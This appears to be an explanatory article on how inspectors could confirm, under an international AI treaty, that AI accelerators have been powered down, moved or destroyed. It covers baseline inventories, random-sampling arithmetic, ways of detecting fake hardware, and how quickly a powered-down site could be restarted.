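# Verifying that AI accelerators have been powered down, moved or destroyed

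## What inspectors would be asked to confirm

An agreement to limit or pause the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would probably have to control the computer hardware that companies use to train their models. States could switch that hardware off, move it to approved sites and restrict what it does there, or destroy it. Verification, which means confirming that a state has done what it promised, matters most between rivals, because each has a motive to keep some hardware running in secret and suspects the other of doing so. International inspectors have decades of practice in confirming the destruction of missiles and chemical weapons, but none with AI hardware, because no agreement of this kind is in force.

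*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward AI much smarter than people. It gives the usual reason for starting with hardware: AI chips are expensive and specialized, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them, while a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

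### Accelerators, racks and data centers

An accelerator is a processor module for AI work, with a computing chip and fast memory on a circuit board. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100, which performs up to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 draws about 1 kilowatt, as much as a small electric heater.

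Accelerators work in groups. A standard H100 server holds eight, along with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies. Technicians mount servers in racks, which are cabinets somewhat taller than a person. The racks stand in rows in a hall that supplies electricity, cooling and network cables, and a data center may have one hall or many. Some newer machines extend beyond a single server. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 fills a rack with 72 accelerators that work almost as one computer, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 accelerators across several racks.

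An inspector cannot treat a data center as a single object that is either there or gone, because its hardware can be removed piece by piece. A technician can take a server out of its rack or, with more trouble, an accelerator out of its server, and a van could carry away many of either.

At 1 kilowatt each, 100,000 H100s need about 100 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 80,000 American homes. Sites of that size are hard to hide. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* maps 96 of the largest data centers, using data from the research group Epoch AI; 76 were operating and 20 were under construction in November 2026. The map does not cover every data center, and small ones would be harder for inspectors to find.

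Scher and colleagues treat 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, as the threshold below which a group of accelerators is too small to matter. They justify this by calculating how long 16 H100s would take to train a model. If the chips work with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and run at half their peak rate, together they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Training a model with 10²² operations, the level above which the draft treaty requires monitoring, would take 7.3 days. Training one with 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the treaty forbids training, would take two years. A cheat with 16 accelerators could therefore train a model, but too slowly to gain much.

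### The vocabulary of inspection

Most of the terms come from arms control. The host is the party whose site is inspected, and the inspector is the party that checks it. The host first makes a declaration, which states which accelerators it has, where they are and what state they are in. Inspectors compare the declaration with the hardware they find, and the list they confirm becomes the baseline inventory, on which every later step depends. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper on the tools that a halt would need, points out that authorities have to know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down.

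A tag identifies an item, so that an inspector who returns in six months can recognize the same accelerator or server. A seal shows whether someone has opened or reconnected something, and need not be strong enough to stop them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities and over 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. Tags, seals and direct observation together can provide a chain of custody, an unbroken record that an item is the same one at each step. If the items are left unwatched in a warehouse for even one night, the chain is broken and the inspector has to identify every item again.

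Hosts will want limits on these inspections because a data center holds customers' data, trained models and engineering that its owner wants to keep from competitors and especially from foreign governments. The usual compromise is managed access, in which inspectors check the claim under agreed limits that protect the host's secrets. The MIRI draft, for instance, would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a site where they monitor training, and would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at the most sensitive facilities.

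### Three claims and how each could be false

Under a verification agreement, a host could make one of three claims about a set of accelerators: that they have been powered down, that they have been moved to an approved site and do only approved work there, or that they have been destroyed. Even a perfect check of these claims would miss any accelerators the host left out of its declaration.

**Powered down** means cut off from electricity. An idle accelerator does not qualify, because it is still on and can start a new job at once. In the simplest kind of false claim, the accelerators never went off. For example, a host could disconnect a site from the public grid in front of inspectors and keep it running on its own generators. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running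 on backup power, as intended. A host could also switch the accelerators off and restart them after the inspectors leave, or fill the powered-down racks with broken accelerators and run the working ones somewhere else.

Powering down is easy to undo, so a host can easily agree to it and later abandon it. The important quantity is the restart time, which is how long the host would need to bring the accelerators back into use. Under the assumptions used above, 10,000 H100s would pass the forbidden threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. An inspector who came once a month and had no seals, cameras or meters in place between visits could miss an entire illegal training run.

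To confirm that accelerators have been **moved**, inspectors would have to establish that they left the old site, that the same ones arrived at the new site, and that from then on they are used only as the agreement permits. A host could send out 1,000 accelerators but deliver only 950, making up the number with 50 cheaper modules in matching cases. It could also replace genuine accelerators after arrival, during what looks like routine repair.

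After confirming that all the accelerators reached the approved site, inspectors would still need to check how they are used. The rules might permit running approved models but not training new ones, and a host could claim to be using its accelerators to serve customers while training a new model on some of them. Inspectors can confirm delivery once, with tags and a count, but they would have to check use for as long as the site operates, with tools much less mature than seals or scales. Moving accelerators also leaves the host with more working equipment than powering them down or destroying them. If the approved site is on the host's own territory and the host expels the inspectors, it could start prohibited work almost immediately, because the accelerators are already connected to power, cooling and a network.

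**Destroyed.** The classic way to fake destruction is to shred dead, obsolete or counterfeit modules and keep the real ones, swapping them at the shredder or on the way there. Destruction can also be incomplete, leaving chips or memory that a workshop could mount on new boards. After complete destruction, the host can only buy or build replacements, and how long that takes depends on whether the factories are still running. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more if the world had given up both its AI chips and the industry that makes them.

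Destruction is permanent, so inspectors do not need to keep monitoring the scrap, but it also makes a mistake more serious. Inspectors who accept a false claim that accelerators are off still know which racks to recheck. If they accept destroyed decoys as real accelerators, the real ones are removed from the inventory and nobody looks for them.

### Where the claims arise in actual proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight published proposals for stopping or limiting AI by treaty. The proposals differ greatly in what inspectors would have to do.

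The MIRI draft, from November 2025, involves all three claims. The United States and China would lead a coalition with a technical body to run the inspections. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into a declared facility, and hand over a register of locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. A large data center could, however, stay where it is, under private ownership, once monitoring began there. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their hardware to a larger site and use it remotely. For any later transfer, a state would give 14 days' notice, wait for approval and let inspectors watch.

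As a fallback, the draft treaty requires the host to switch off accelerators when the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what they are doing. Inspectors or other approved means must then continually verify that the accelerators stay off. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies that they have been destroyed. Otherwise, a host could explain any gap in the register by saying that the missing chips had failed and been thrown away. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses for negotiators to revise, and say that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

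Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), centers on moving accelerators to sites that both the United States and China audit. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the two countries strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this course but does not predict that it will happen. A short news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), calls the sites "whitesites" and puts the share of chips under tracking at 98.5%. At that rate, 150,000 of every ten million accelerators would be untracked. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) explains that Plan A would begin by checking that the audited accelerators do only inference (running finished models) and would add verified training later.

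Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote Plan A, has also proposed a much simpler deal in which each side destroys a fraction of its chips when AI reaches an agreed level of capability. He reasons that inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed far more easily than they can confirm that a working chip is not being used to advance AI. Greenblatt grants that a well-run comprehensive deal would probably be better, because it would keep the hardware available for safety research and ordinary business. The simple deal also requires each side to know roughly how many chips the other has, because hidden chips matter more as the known stock shrinks.

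Whole-lab inspection would leave the accelerators on. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would walk the data centers, question staff, and have read-only access to code, internal messages and records of computing jobs. To find hardware outside the declared sites, they would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing capacity that companies had declared, and check satellite images and electricity use as a further precaution. The proposal depends almost entirely on confirming the claim about use, which people would check instead of special instruments.

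The obvious drawback is the loss of secrecy, since a rival's inspectors would see almost everything. AI Frontiers argues that inspection would reveal little more than these companies already leak through staff turnover and espionage. That may be true of the companies, but a defense ministry whose own work runs in the same data centers would be harder to persuade. Neither government has agreed to anything like these inspections.

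Some plans for slowing AI development would not require accelerators to be powered down, moved or destroyed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, propose that companies log and disclose how they divide their computing capacity. In their example, the share used for research on stronger AI falls from 66% to 20%, and every accelerator stays on. Inspectors would then audit these records, which companies could manipulate.

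### Where politics stood in late 2026

Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which followed an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI connected to its own internal testing. According to experts cited by Fortune (2026), the companies wanted government-backed rules that could verify a slowdown and bind everyone at once, because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground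 to less cautious rivals.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent safety evaluators but also wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster. As White describes it, Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators inside the companies and common standards among democracies, and looks to international agreements later, so it is still far from physical checks such as seals on racks.

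A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded by accusing American organizations of "fearmongering", although the head of the Ministry of State Security warned of AI's dangers to the Communist Party. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in mid-September that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's coming meeting. As of early December 2026, no international agreement required anyone to switch off, move or destroy accelerators.

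David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking use are not ready, so a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The data centers could turn back on once better tools were available. David disclaims any expertise, but specialists' work also suggests that the tools are not ready. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, is still proposing a design and inviting objections to it. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, find that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

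Advocates of whole-lab inspection accept that the instruments are immature, but they argue that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for them because human inspectors with enough access could do the job. The dispute is therefore largely about how much each government would let the other's inspectors see. If inspectors had very wide access, many accelerators could stay on from the start. If governments refused it, a pause in the near future would depend on confirming cruder claims, such as that accelerators are off or have been moved or destroyed.

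## Counting and identifying accelerators before anything changes

If a host announces that it has switched off or destroyed 100,000 accelerators, inspectors need a baseline inventory to know what share of its stock that is. The best time to make one is while the hardware is still running in its racks, because a working accelerator in its server is far easier to identify than one in a crate. Nobody has made such an inventory under a treaty. The closest precedents are the checks that manufacturers and the US Commerce Department carry out on exported servers, and prosecutors say smugglers set out to fool both with dummies.

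### Making the list

The parties first have to agree on what counts as one item. One NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack could go into a register as one machine, 36 "superchips" or 72 accelerators. People in the industry already mix up these units. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database notes that a phrase like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 individual accelerators.

The module is the sensible unit to count, because it has its own serial number and a technician can move it to another machine. Whole servers are the quickest to count, but someone could remove the accelerators and leave the server in its rack. Counting bare chips would detect this, but each chip sits under a heat sink, so an inspector would have to take the module apart to read the chip's markings. Where two accelerators share a board, as in the GB200, the register can list both under the board's serial number.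 The register should also record each module's server and rack so that inspectors can find the module again.

The host then declares every accelerator it holds at a fixed hour, with its model, serial number, location and condition. The list should include spares and units awaiting repair, since a spare can be installed in a server later. The host's management software can usually read out the serial numbers in minutes, but the host controls that software and could make it report false ones. An operator could also claim that missing accelerators had just been shipped out. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) suggests that sites keep each accelerator for a minimum period after it arrives, so that an operator cannot explain every missing one this way.

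Next, inspectors compare the declaration with the records of makers and sellers. A serial number that no factory issued, or that appears at two sites, points to a fake. The records are even more useful when they list an accelerator that the maker shipped to the host but the host did not declare, because inspectors would never find it by examining the declared ones.

NVIDIA has already made this kind of comparison for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA accelerators between 2023 and November 2025, but NVIDIA catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, since some of the accelerators could have been in storage or in transit to a customer, and Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. An inspector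 who found such a gap would still want an explanation for every missing serial number.

The first buyer in a maker's sales records may not be the final owner, because makers often sell to companies that assemble servers, and accelerators also change hands later. Inspectors would also be relying on records kept by companies in the rival state, such as NVIDIA's for Chinese inspectors and Huawei's for American ones. The records reveal what the host bought, when, and from whom, so hosts would probably insist on managed access to them too.

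### How large a sample

Closely examining all 100,000 accelerators at a large site could take months. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose checking a random sample of the declared accelerators, which they consider feasible now, unlike most of the more technical tools they review. In Baker's description, inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the declaration, the operator gives them access, and the inspectors check that each selected accelerator is there.

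Suppose that a share *f* of the declared accelerators is false, meaning missing or fake. One random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − *f*. If inspectors make *n* checks, all of them miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false accelerator is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a declaration of 100,000 accelerators of which 1% are false, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching the falsehood. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need about 2,950. (The formula itself gives 2,995. The true figure is slightly lower because inspectors would not check the same accelerator twice.)

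The size of the site hardly affects the number of checks needed. A site with a million accelerators would also need about 300 checks to expose a 1% falsehood. But 1% of a million is 10,000 accelerators, and even at a site with 100,000 it is 1,000, more than 60 times the MIRI draft treaty's threshold for concern of 16. Sampling needs far more checks to rule out frauds that small. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 16 false entries among 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 17,000 accelerators, or roughly one in six.

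Random sampling could also work for the world's whole stock of accelerators. If a global register listed 20 million accelerators and 10,000 of the entries were false, about 6,000 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. Baker makes a deliberately pessimistic version of this calculation, with 2.5 billion chips, and gets between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of catching a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips. For comparison, the IAEA verifies about 25,000 seals a year. If each check takes 100 accelerators out of use for a day, as Baker assumes, a host with 100,000 accelerators at a site would lose about 0.8% of the site's yearly computing capacity to 2,950 checks.

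The formula holds only if the checks are random and independent. A host that learns the sample in advance can put genuine accelerators where inspectors will look, so inspectors should draw the numbers on site, after the host has handed over its declaration. The checks may also not be independent if inspectors save walking by opening only 38 servers and checking all eight accelerators in each, for a total of 304 checks. If the host has filled 1% of its servers entirely with fakes, those 304 checks amount to only 38 independent ones, and the chance of detection falls from 95% to about 32%.

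If inspectors recognize only half of the fakes they handle, they need about 600 checks to have the same chance of finding one as they would with 300 checks and a perfect test. Honest mistakes can also cause false alarms. If 1% of the entries in a register are clerical errors, a sample of 300 will turn up about three mismatches. The parties would need to agree beforehand how long the host has to explain a mismatch and when inspectors may enlarge the sample.

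A sample drawn from the declaration cannot expose accelerators that the host left out, so inspectors also have to choose slots in the racks and check that the declaration lists what they find there. Baker further suggests counting the accelerators in each server room, visiting rooms that supposedly hold none, and comparing the building with its plans to find hidden rooms. Inspectors would watch the exits throughout, since a host could otherwise move undeclared servers from room to room ahead of them.

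### Telling a real accelerator from a fake

Inspectors have to decide whether each accelerator in the sample is what its label says. The US Department of Justice alleges that a group diverting servers to China staged thousands of non-working replicas for a compliance audit by the manufacturer, Super Micro, in August 2025, and later reused some of them for a check by the Commerce Department. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), two of the brokers prepared for that check, in December 2025, by using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas. Fortune reported in March 2026 that, according to prosecutors, surveillance cameras had filmed them. One of the two, Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty, while a Super Micro co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super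 Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

The dummies did not work, so anyone who plugged one in would have discovered it was fake. A state trying to cheat on a treaty could make much better fakes, for instance by putting old or weak accelerators in the cases of new ones. Inspectors could respond with ordinary engineering tests, though nobody has yet tried these on AI hardware against a state determined to pass them.

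Weighing servers is the cheapest check. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so an empty case would be obvious, and the host reveals nothing sensitive by allowing the weighing. But the host could make an empty case weigh the same by putting a few steel plates inside.

An X-ray image shows whether a module contains a large computing chip with stacks of memory beside it. Metal heat sinks blur the image, so technicians may have to remove them first. A broken accelerator looks the same as a working one, and a less powerful model can look the same as a more powerful one. For example, NVIDIA's H20, which the company designed to satisfy American export rules, uses the same basic chip as the H100 with many of its computing units disabled. X-rays also reveal the board's layout, which matters most for companies that design their own accelerators. An information barrier, an idea from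 work on authenticating nuclear warheads, could compare the image with a reference and display only whether they match.

Cryptographic identity is stronger evidence than either. Some accelerators, including the H100, contain a private key, a secret number unique to each chip. The inspector sends the accelerator a fresh random number, the accelerator signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a public key that the maker has certified. The host can't pass one accelerator off as another by moving a sticker, because the key stays inside the chip. The check takes seconds, so inspectors could run it on every accelerator at a site, and it reveals little beyond a list of identities and perhaps firmware versions.

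If the host can extract the key, however, any other device can pose as that accelerator. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against the most capable states, which would have unlimited physical access to the hardware. The same weakness affects schemes in which chips report their own location. A dummy could also pass the inspector's number over a hidden link to a genuine accelerator elsewhere and return that accelerator's signature, so the server should be off the network during the check. Manufacturers that certify real accelerators could also certify fake ones, so each side has to trust the other's industry.

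A timed test run checks what the accelerator can do, whatever its label or key. The inspector might supply two tables of random numbers, each with 16,384 rows and columns, and ask for their matrix product, which takes about 8.8 trillion operations. An H100 working at 60% of its peak rate finishes in about 15 milliseconds, while an H20, whose peak is about 148 trillion operations a second, needs at least 59 milliseconds. The inspector would repeat the run many times with new numbers, so that the host cannot prepare answers, and again with the network disconnected. An ordinary laptop can check the result in under 2 billion operations. The inspector multiplies the returned product by a random column of numbers, does the same with the two original tables in turn, and sees whether the results agree within rounding error.

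A host cannot make a weak accelerator run faster than its design allows, but it can easily slow down a strong one. The timed run can therefore show that an accelerator has at least a certain capacity, but not that it has no more. This helps inspectors preparing to watch a destruction, because the host would be trying to pass off weak parts as strong. It does not help if the host registers strong accelerators as weak ones to reduce its declared total. Genuine accelerators that have broken down also fail the run, so inspectors would have to check those with X-rays and sales records instead. The host has to stop its work and clear the memory before the run, and inspectors may learn something about its software and cooling.

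No single check is enough. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about the related problem of proving that a factory made a chip as designed. It recommends layers of protection, with the strictest for the most important chips. For a baseline inventory, that could mean reading the serial number and cryptographic identity of every accelerator, making timed runs on the random sample, and X-raying only those that fail a check or look odd.

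Inspectors attach tags last, because every later inspector will treat a tagged item as genuine, even if it is a dummy. The hair dryer example also shows that an ordinary sticker offers little protection. A better tag tears when someone lifts it, or has a random pattern, such as glitter set in clear resin, that inspectors photograph and compare on the next visit. If each server holds eight accelerators, inspectors could protect 100,000 accelerators with 12,500 seals, one across each server's lid. But a technician who opens a server for a routine repair breaks the seal, and an inspector then has to identify what is inside again.

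### How many accelerators a country has

Hosts do not always declare everything. Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons, for example, was incomplete. Inspectors therefore need an independent estimate of the number of accelerators in the country to compare with the host's declaration.

Public estimates are rough. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten reported, using data from Epoch AI, that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China without a named owner, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

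Nobody followed the "traced" chips individually. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership estimates explains that its researchers start from the makers' revenue and divide the chips among buyers using analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. They attribute about 21% of NVIDIA's data center sales to Microsoft this way. That may be accurate, but it gives an inspector no serial numbers to look for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also covers ownership, not location, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips.

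Far fewer chips have a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share at identified sites at 15%. Epoch AI has since expanded its search, and its *AI data centers* gave its coverage in September 2026 as 44% of global AI computing capacity, across 86 sites. By late November it listed 99 sites, and its newest estimate, for December 3, is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The rise from 15% to 46% overstates the progress, because the older figure counts chips while the newer ones measure capacity, and the largest sites tend to have the newest and most powerful accelerators. On the central estimate, more than half of the world's capacity is still at sites outside the database. Most of those sites are probably small or outside the United States, where coverage is thinner, rather than secret.

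A treaty between two countries needs national totals, which are harder to determine because American companies build abroad and Chinese companies rent capacity overseas. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including what China made itself. The Federal Reserve (2026) advises treating as lower bounds another set of figures for China, which covers only confirmed systems.

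Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably identify only data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Their evidence is one study, in which a program that sorts satellite images recognized every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Larger data centers are easier to recognize because of their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data center can fit in a 2,000-square-meter building but still need cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building that small. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's, and at 100 kilowatts, the whole installation fits in a 12-meter container.

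Even a ten-megawatt site may go undetected. Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment would make it impossible to rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even a site with 10,000 could quickly exceed the draft treaty's training limit.

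Electricity records have much the same gap, because a 100-kilowatt load doesn't stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Nuclear inspectors have mostly relied on others telling them where to look. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War.

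New accelerators are easier to track than existing ones because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced computing chips, and three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if inspectors tracked every new accelerator from the factory, they would only have to search for hidden ones made before the agreement began. There are already a great many of these, and the number grows every month that new accelerators go untracked.

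### What an undercount does to an agreement

Small errors in the total matter more as the agreed cut gets deeper. Suppose that a share *u* of a country's accelerators never entered the count, and that the agreement then destroys a share *d* of those that did. The share of the whole stock that remains is

1 − *d*(1 − *u*)

With *d* at 90% and *u* at 5%, that comes to 14.5% instead of the intended 10%. A country that started with 10 million accelerators would keep 1.45 million instead of 1 million, including 500,000 that no inspector had ever seen. If the other side counted honestly, it would have about two-thirds as many. With the same undercount, a 50% cut leaves 52.5%, which hardly changes the balance, but a 99% cut leaves almost 6%, nearly six times what the parties agreed. The same arithmetic applies to powering accelerators down.

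Greenblatt, who proposed the simple chip-destruction deal, guesses that intelligence agencies could easily estimate the other side's total to within 5%. He reasons that countries will not start hiding chips in earnest until late, so ordinary business records will exist. One objection, made in a reply to the proposal, is that estimates of Huawei's chip output in 2025 by the research firm SemiAnalysis and by Bloomberg differ by 50%, and that intelligence agencies are unlikely to do better than independent researchers soon. Another objection in the reply is that China might reasonably distrust production records from American manufacturers.

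The Huawei example concerns only one company's output in one year. If those chips made up a fifth of China's stock, miscounting them by half would change the total by about 10%. Smuggling is a bigger problem for Greenblatt's guess. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, on top of roughly 1.2 million that China bought legally or made. The total could be from 1.5 to 2.8 million. Intelligence agencies can presumably use informants and intercepted messages to narrow that range, but narrowing it to 5% either way would be a remarkable improvement on the public evidence. The guess is more plausible for the United States, where a few large companies that publish accounts own most of the accelerators.

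Negotiators could allow for this by making the first cut modest. If a fifth of a country's accelerators are missing from the count, a 50% cut to the counted ones leaves 60% of the true stock, while a 90% cut leaves 28%, almost three times the intended share. Deeper cuts could follow as inspectors reconcile sales records and find more of the missing hardware.

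## Confirming that powered-down accelerators stay off

Once inspectors have a baseline inventory, they can watch the host cut the power and confirm within a day or so that a data center's accelerators are powered down. They then have to make sure the accelerators stay off for months or years. Nobody has yet monitored AI hardware this way under an agreement, but the tools are ordinary. Nuclear inspectors used seals and cameras on shut-down equipment in Iran and North Korea, with mixed results. How closely inspectors need to watch depends mostly on how fast the host could restart the accelerators.

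### Degrees of off

An idle accelerator still uses electricity. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power use of H100s ten times a second at a US national laboratory. An H100 averaged 72.5 watts when idle and about 695 under heavy load. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the accelerators alone would therefore use more than 7 megawatts when idle and nearly 70 under heavy load.

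The rest of the server also draws power. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk et al., 2024) found that a server with eight H100s peaked at about 8.4 kilowatts during training, below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts. That is 1.05 kilowatts per accelerator, before cooling. Estimates for whole sites are higher. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, which would be about 140 megawatts for the same number of chips. The examples below use a round figure of 100 megawatts, which is slightly low, so a real site would be slightly easier to detect than they suggest.

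"Off" can mean several states, which differ mainly in how long a restart takes. The times in this table are rough estimates for restarting 100,000 accelerators, assuming the host has trained staff and no missing parts. Each state from the third row down includes the steps in the rows above it.

| State | What the host must do to restart | Rough restart time |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Start a job | Seconds to minutes |
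| Switched off in software | Send a command to each server | Minutes |
| Breakers open | Close the breakers in stages and restart the cooling | Hours to a day |
| Power and network parts removed | Refit power supplies, cables and switches | Days to two weeks |
| Coolant drained | Refill, flush and leak-test the pipes | One to three weeks |
| Accelerators taken out and stored under seal | Bring them back, refit and test them | Three weeks to several months |

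Neither switching servers off in software nor opening the breakers counts as powering down the accelerators. A server switched off in software keeps a small management processor running so that staff can restart it remotely, and they could restart a whole site this way from another city. Opening the breakers does cut power to the accelerators, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator of a centralized site can cut all the power from a single point. However, the operator can also restore the power from that point.

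The best evidence for the longest restart times comes from construction. NVIDIA reported in October 2024 that xAI began training on Colossus, its 100,000-accelerator machine in Memphis, 19 days after the first rack arrived. A host that had stored whole racks and still had power and cooling in its building might match that. Refitting loose accelerators would be slower. If two technicians need two hours to refit and test the eight accelerators in a server, 50 pairs working day and night would take about three weeks to finish 12,500 servers, and 200 pairs would take a little over five days. The host can shorten the restart time by training more people and stockpiling spare parts, so inspectors would have to watch for both.

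### How long a restarted site needs

Suppose that each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's peak rate on 16-bit numbers. If the host restarts *N* accelerators, the time they need to reach the draft treaty's training cap of 10²⁴ operations is

10²⁴ / (*N* × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

For 100,000 accelerators this is 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. Under the more optimistic assumptions used in the earlier calculations, with 8-bit numbers, it would take less than three hours. Scher and colleagues also propose a lower cap of 10²³ operations on further training of models that existed before the agreement, which the restarted site would reach in 42 minutes. In practice, faults would delay a machine this large, but perhaps by hours or days, not months.

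A smaller restart takes longer and draws less power:

| Accelerators restarted | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | 9.5 months |
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years |

The run in each row uses the same amount of energy, about 700 megawatt-hours. A host can make an illegal run less conspicuous by using fewer accelerators, but the run then takes longer, which gives inspectors more time to find it.

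The warning that other governments get is roughly the restart time plus the length of the run, minus the delay before inspectors learn that the restart has begun. If the host has only opened the breakers, and closing them takes 12 hours, a seven-hour run would pass the cap 19 hours after the restart began. Weekly visits would usually come too late, and even a prompt response to an alarm might not help. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored site within 12 hours of leaving an international airport. If the accelerators had been idle rather than powered down, a team that arrived 12 hours after the first alarm would be five hours too late to stop the run from passing the cap.

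If accelerators in sealed storage take three weeks to restart and a camera reports the first broken seal within an hour, governments have about three weeks to respond. Protection therefore requires both a long restart time and continuous monitoring. Periodic visits are useful for checking that the monitoring equipment still works, but they can't replace it.

### Power meters

Electricity reaches a large data center through a substation. It then passes through transformers and through batteries that bridge short outages, and reaches the racks on branch circuits, each with its own breaker. Inspectors can meter the electricity where it enters the site, on the branch circuits, or both.

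A site electricity meter is cheap, reveals almost nothing about the host's business, and would detect any large restart. A site that drew 100 megawatts in operation might need 1 megawatt after the shutdown for lighting, fire protection and security. Restarting a tenth of the accelerators would raise that to about 11 megawatts. Inspectors can also compare the meter's readings with the electricity company's records.

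The same meter cannot rule out a restart of 16 accelerators, the number at which monitoring begins under the draft treaty. They draw about 16 kilowatts, or 0.016% of 100 megawatts. A good billing meter is accurate to about 0.2%, or 200 kilowatts at 100 megawatts, so its error alone could hide 200 accelerators. The problem is worst if part of the site stays on for permitted work, because normal changes in that work's power use would be far larger than 16 kilowatts.

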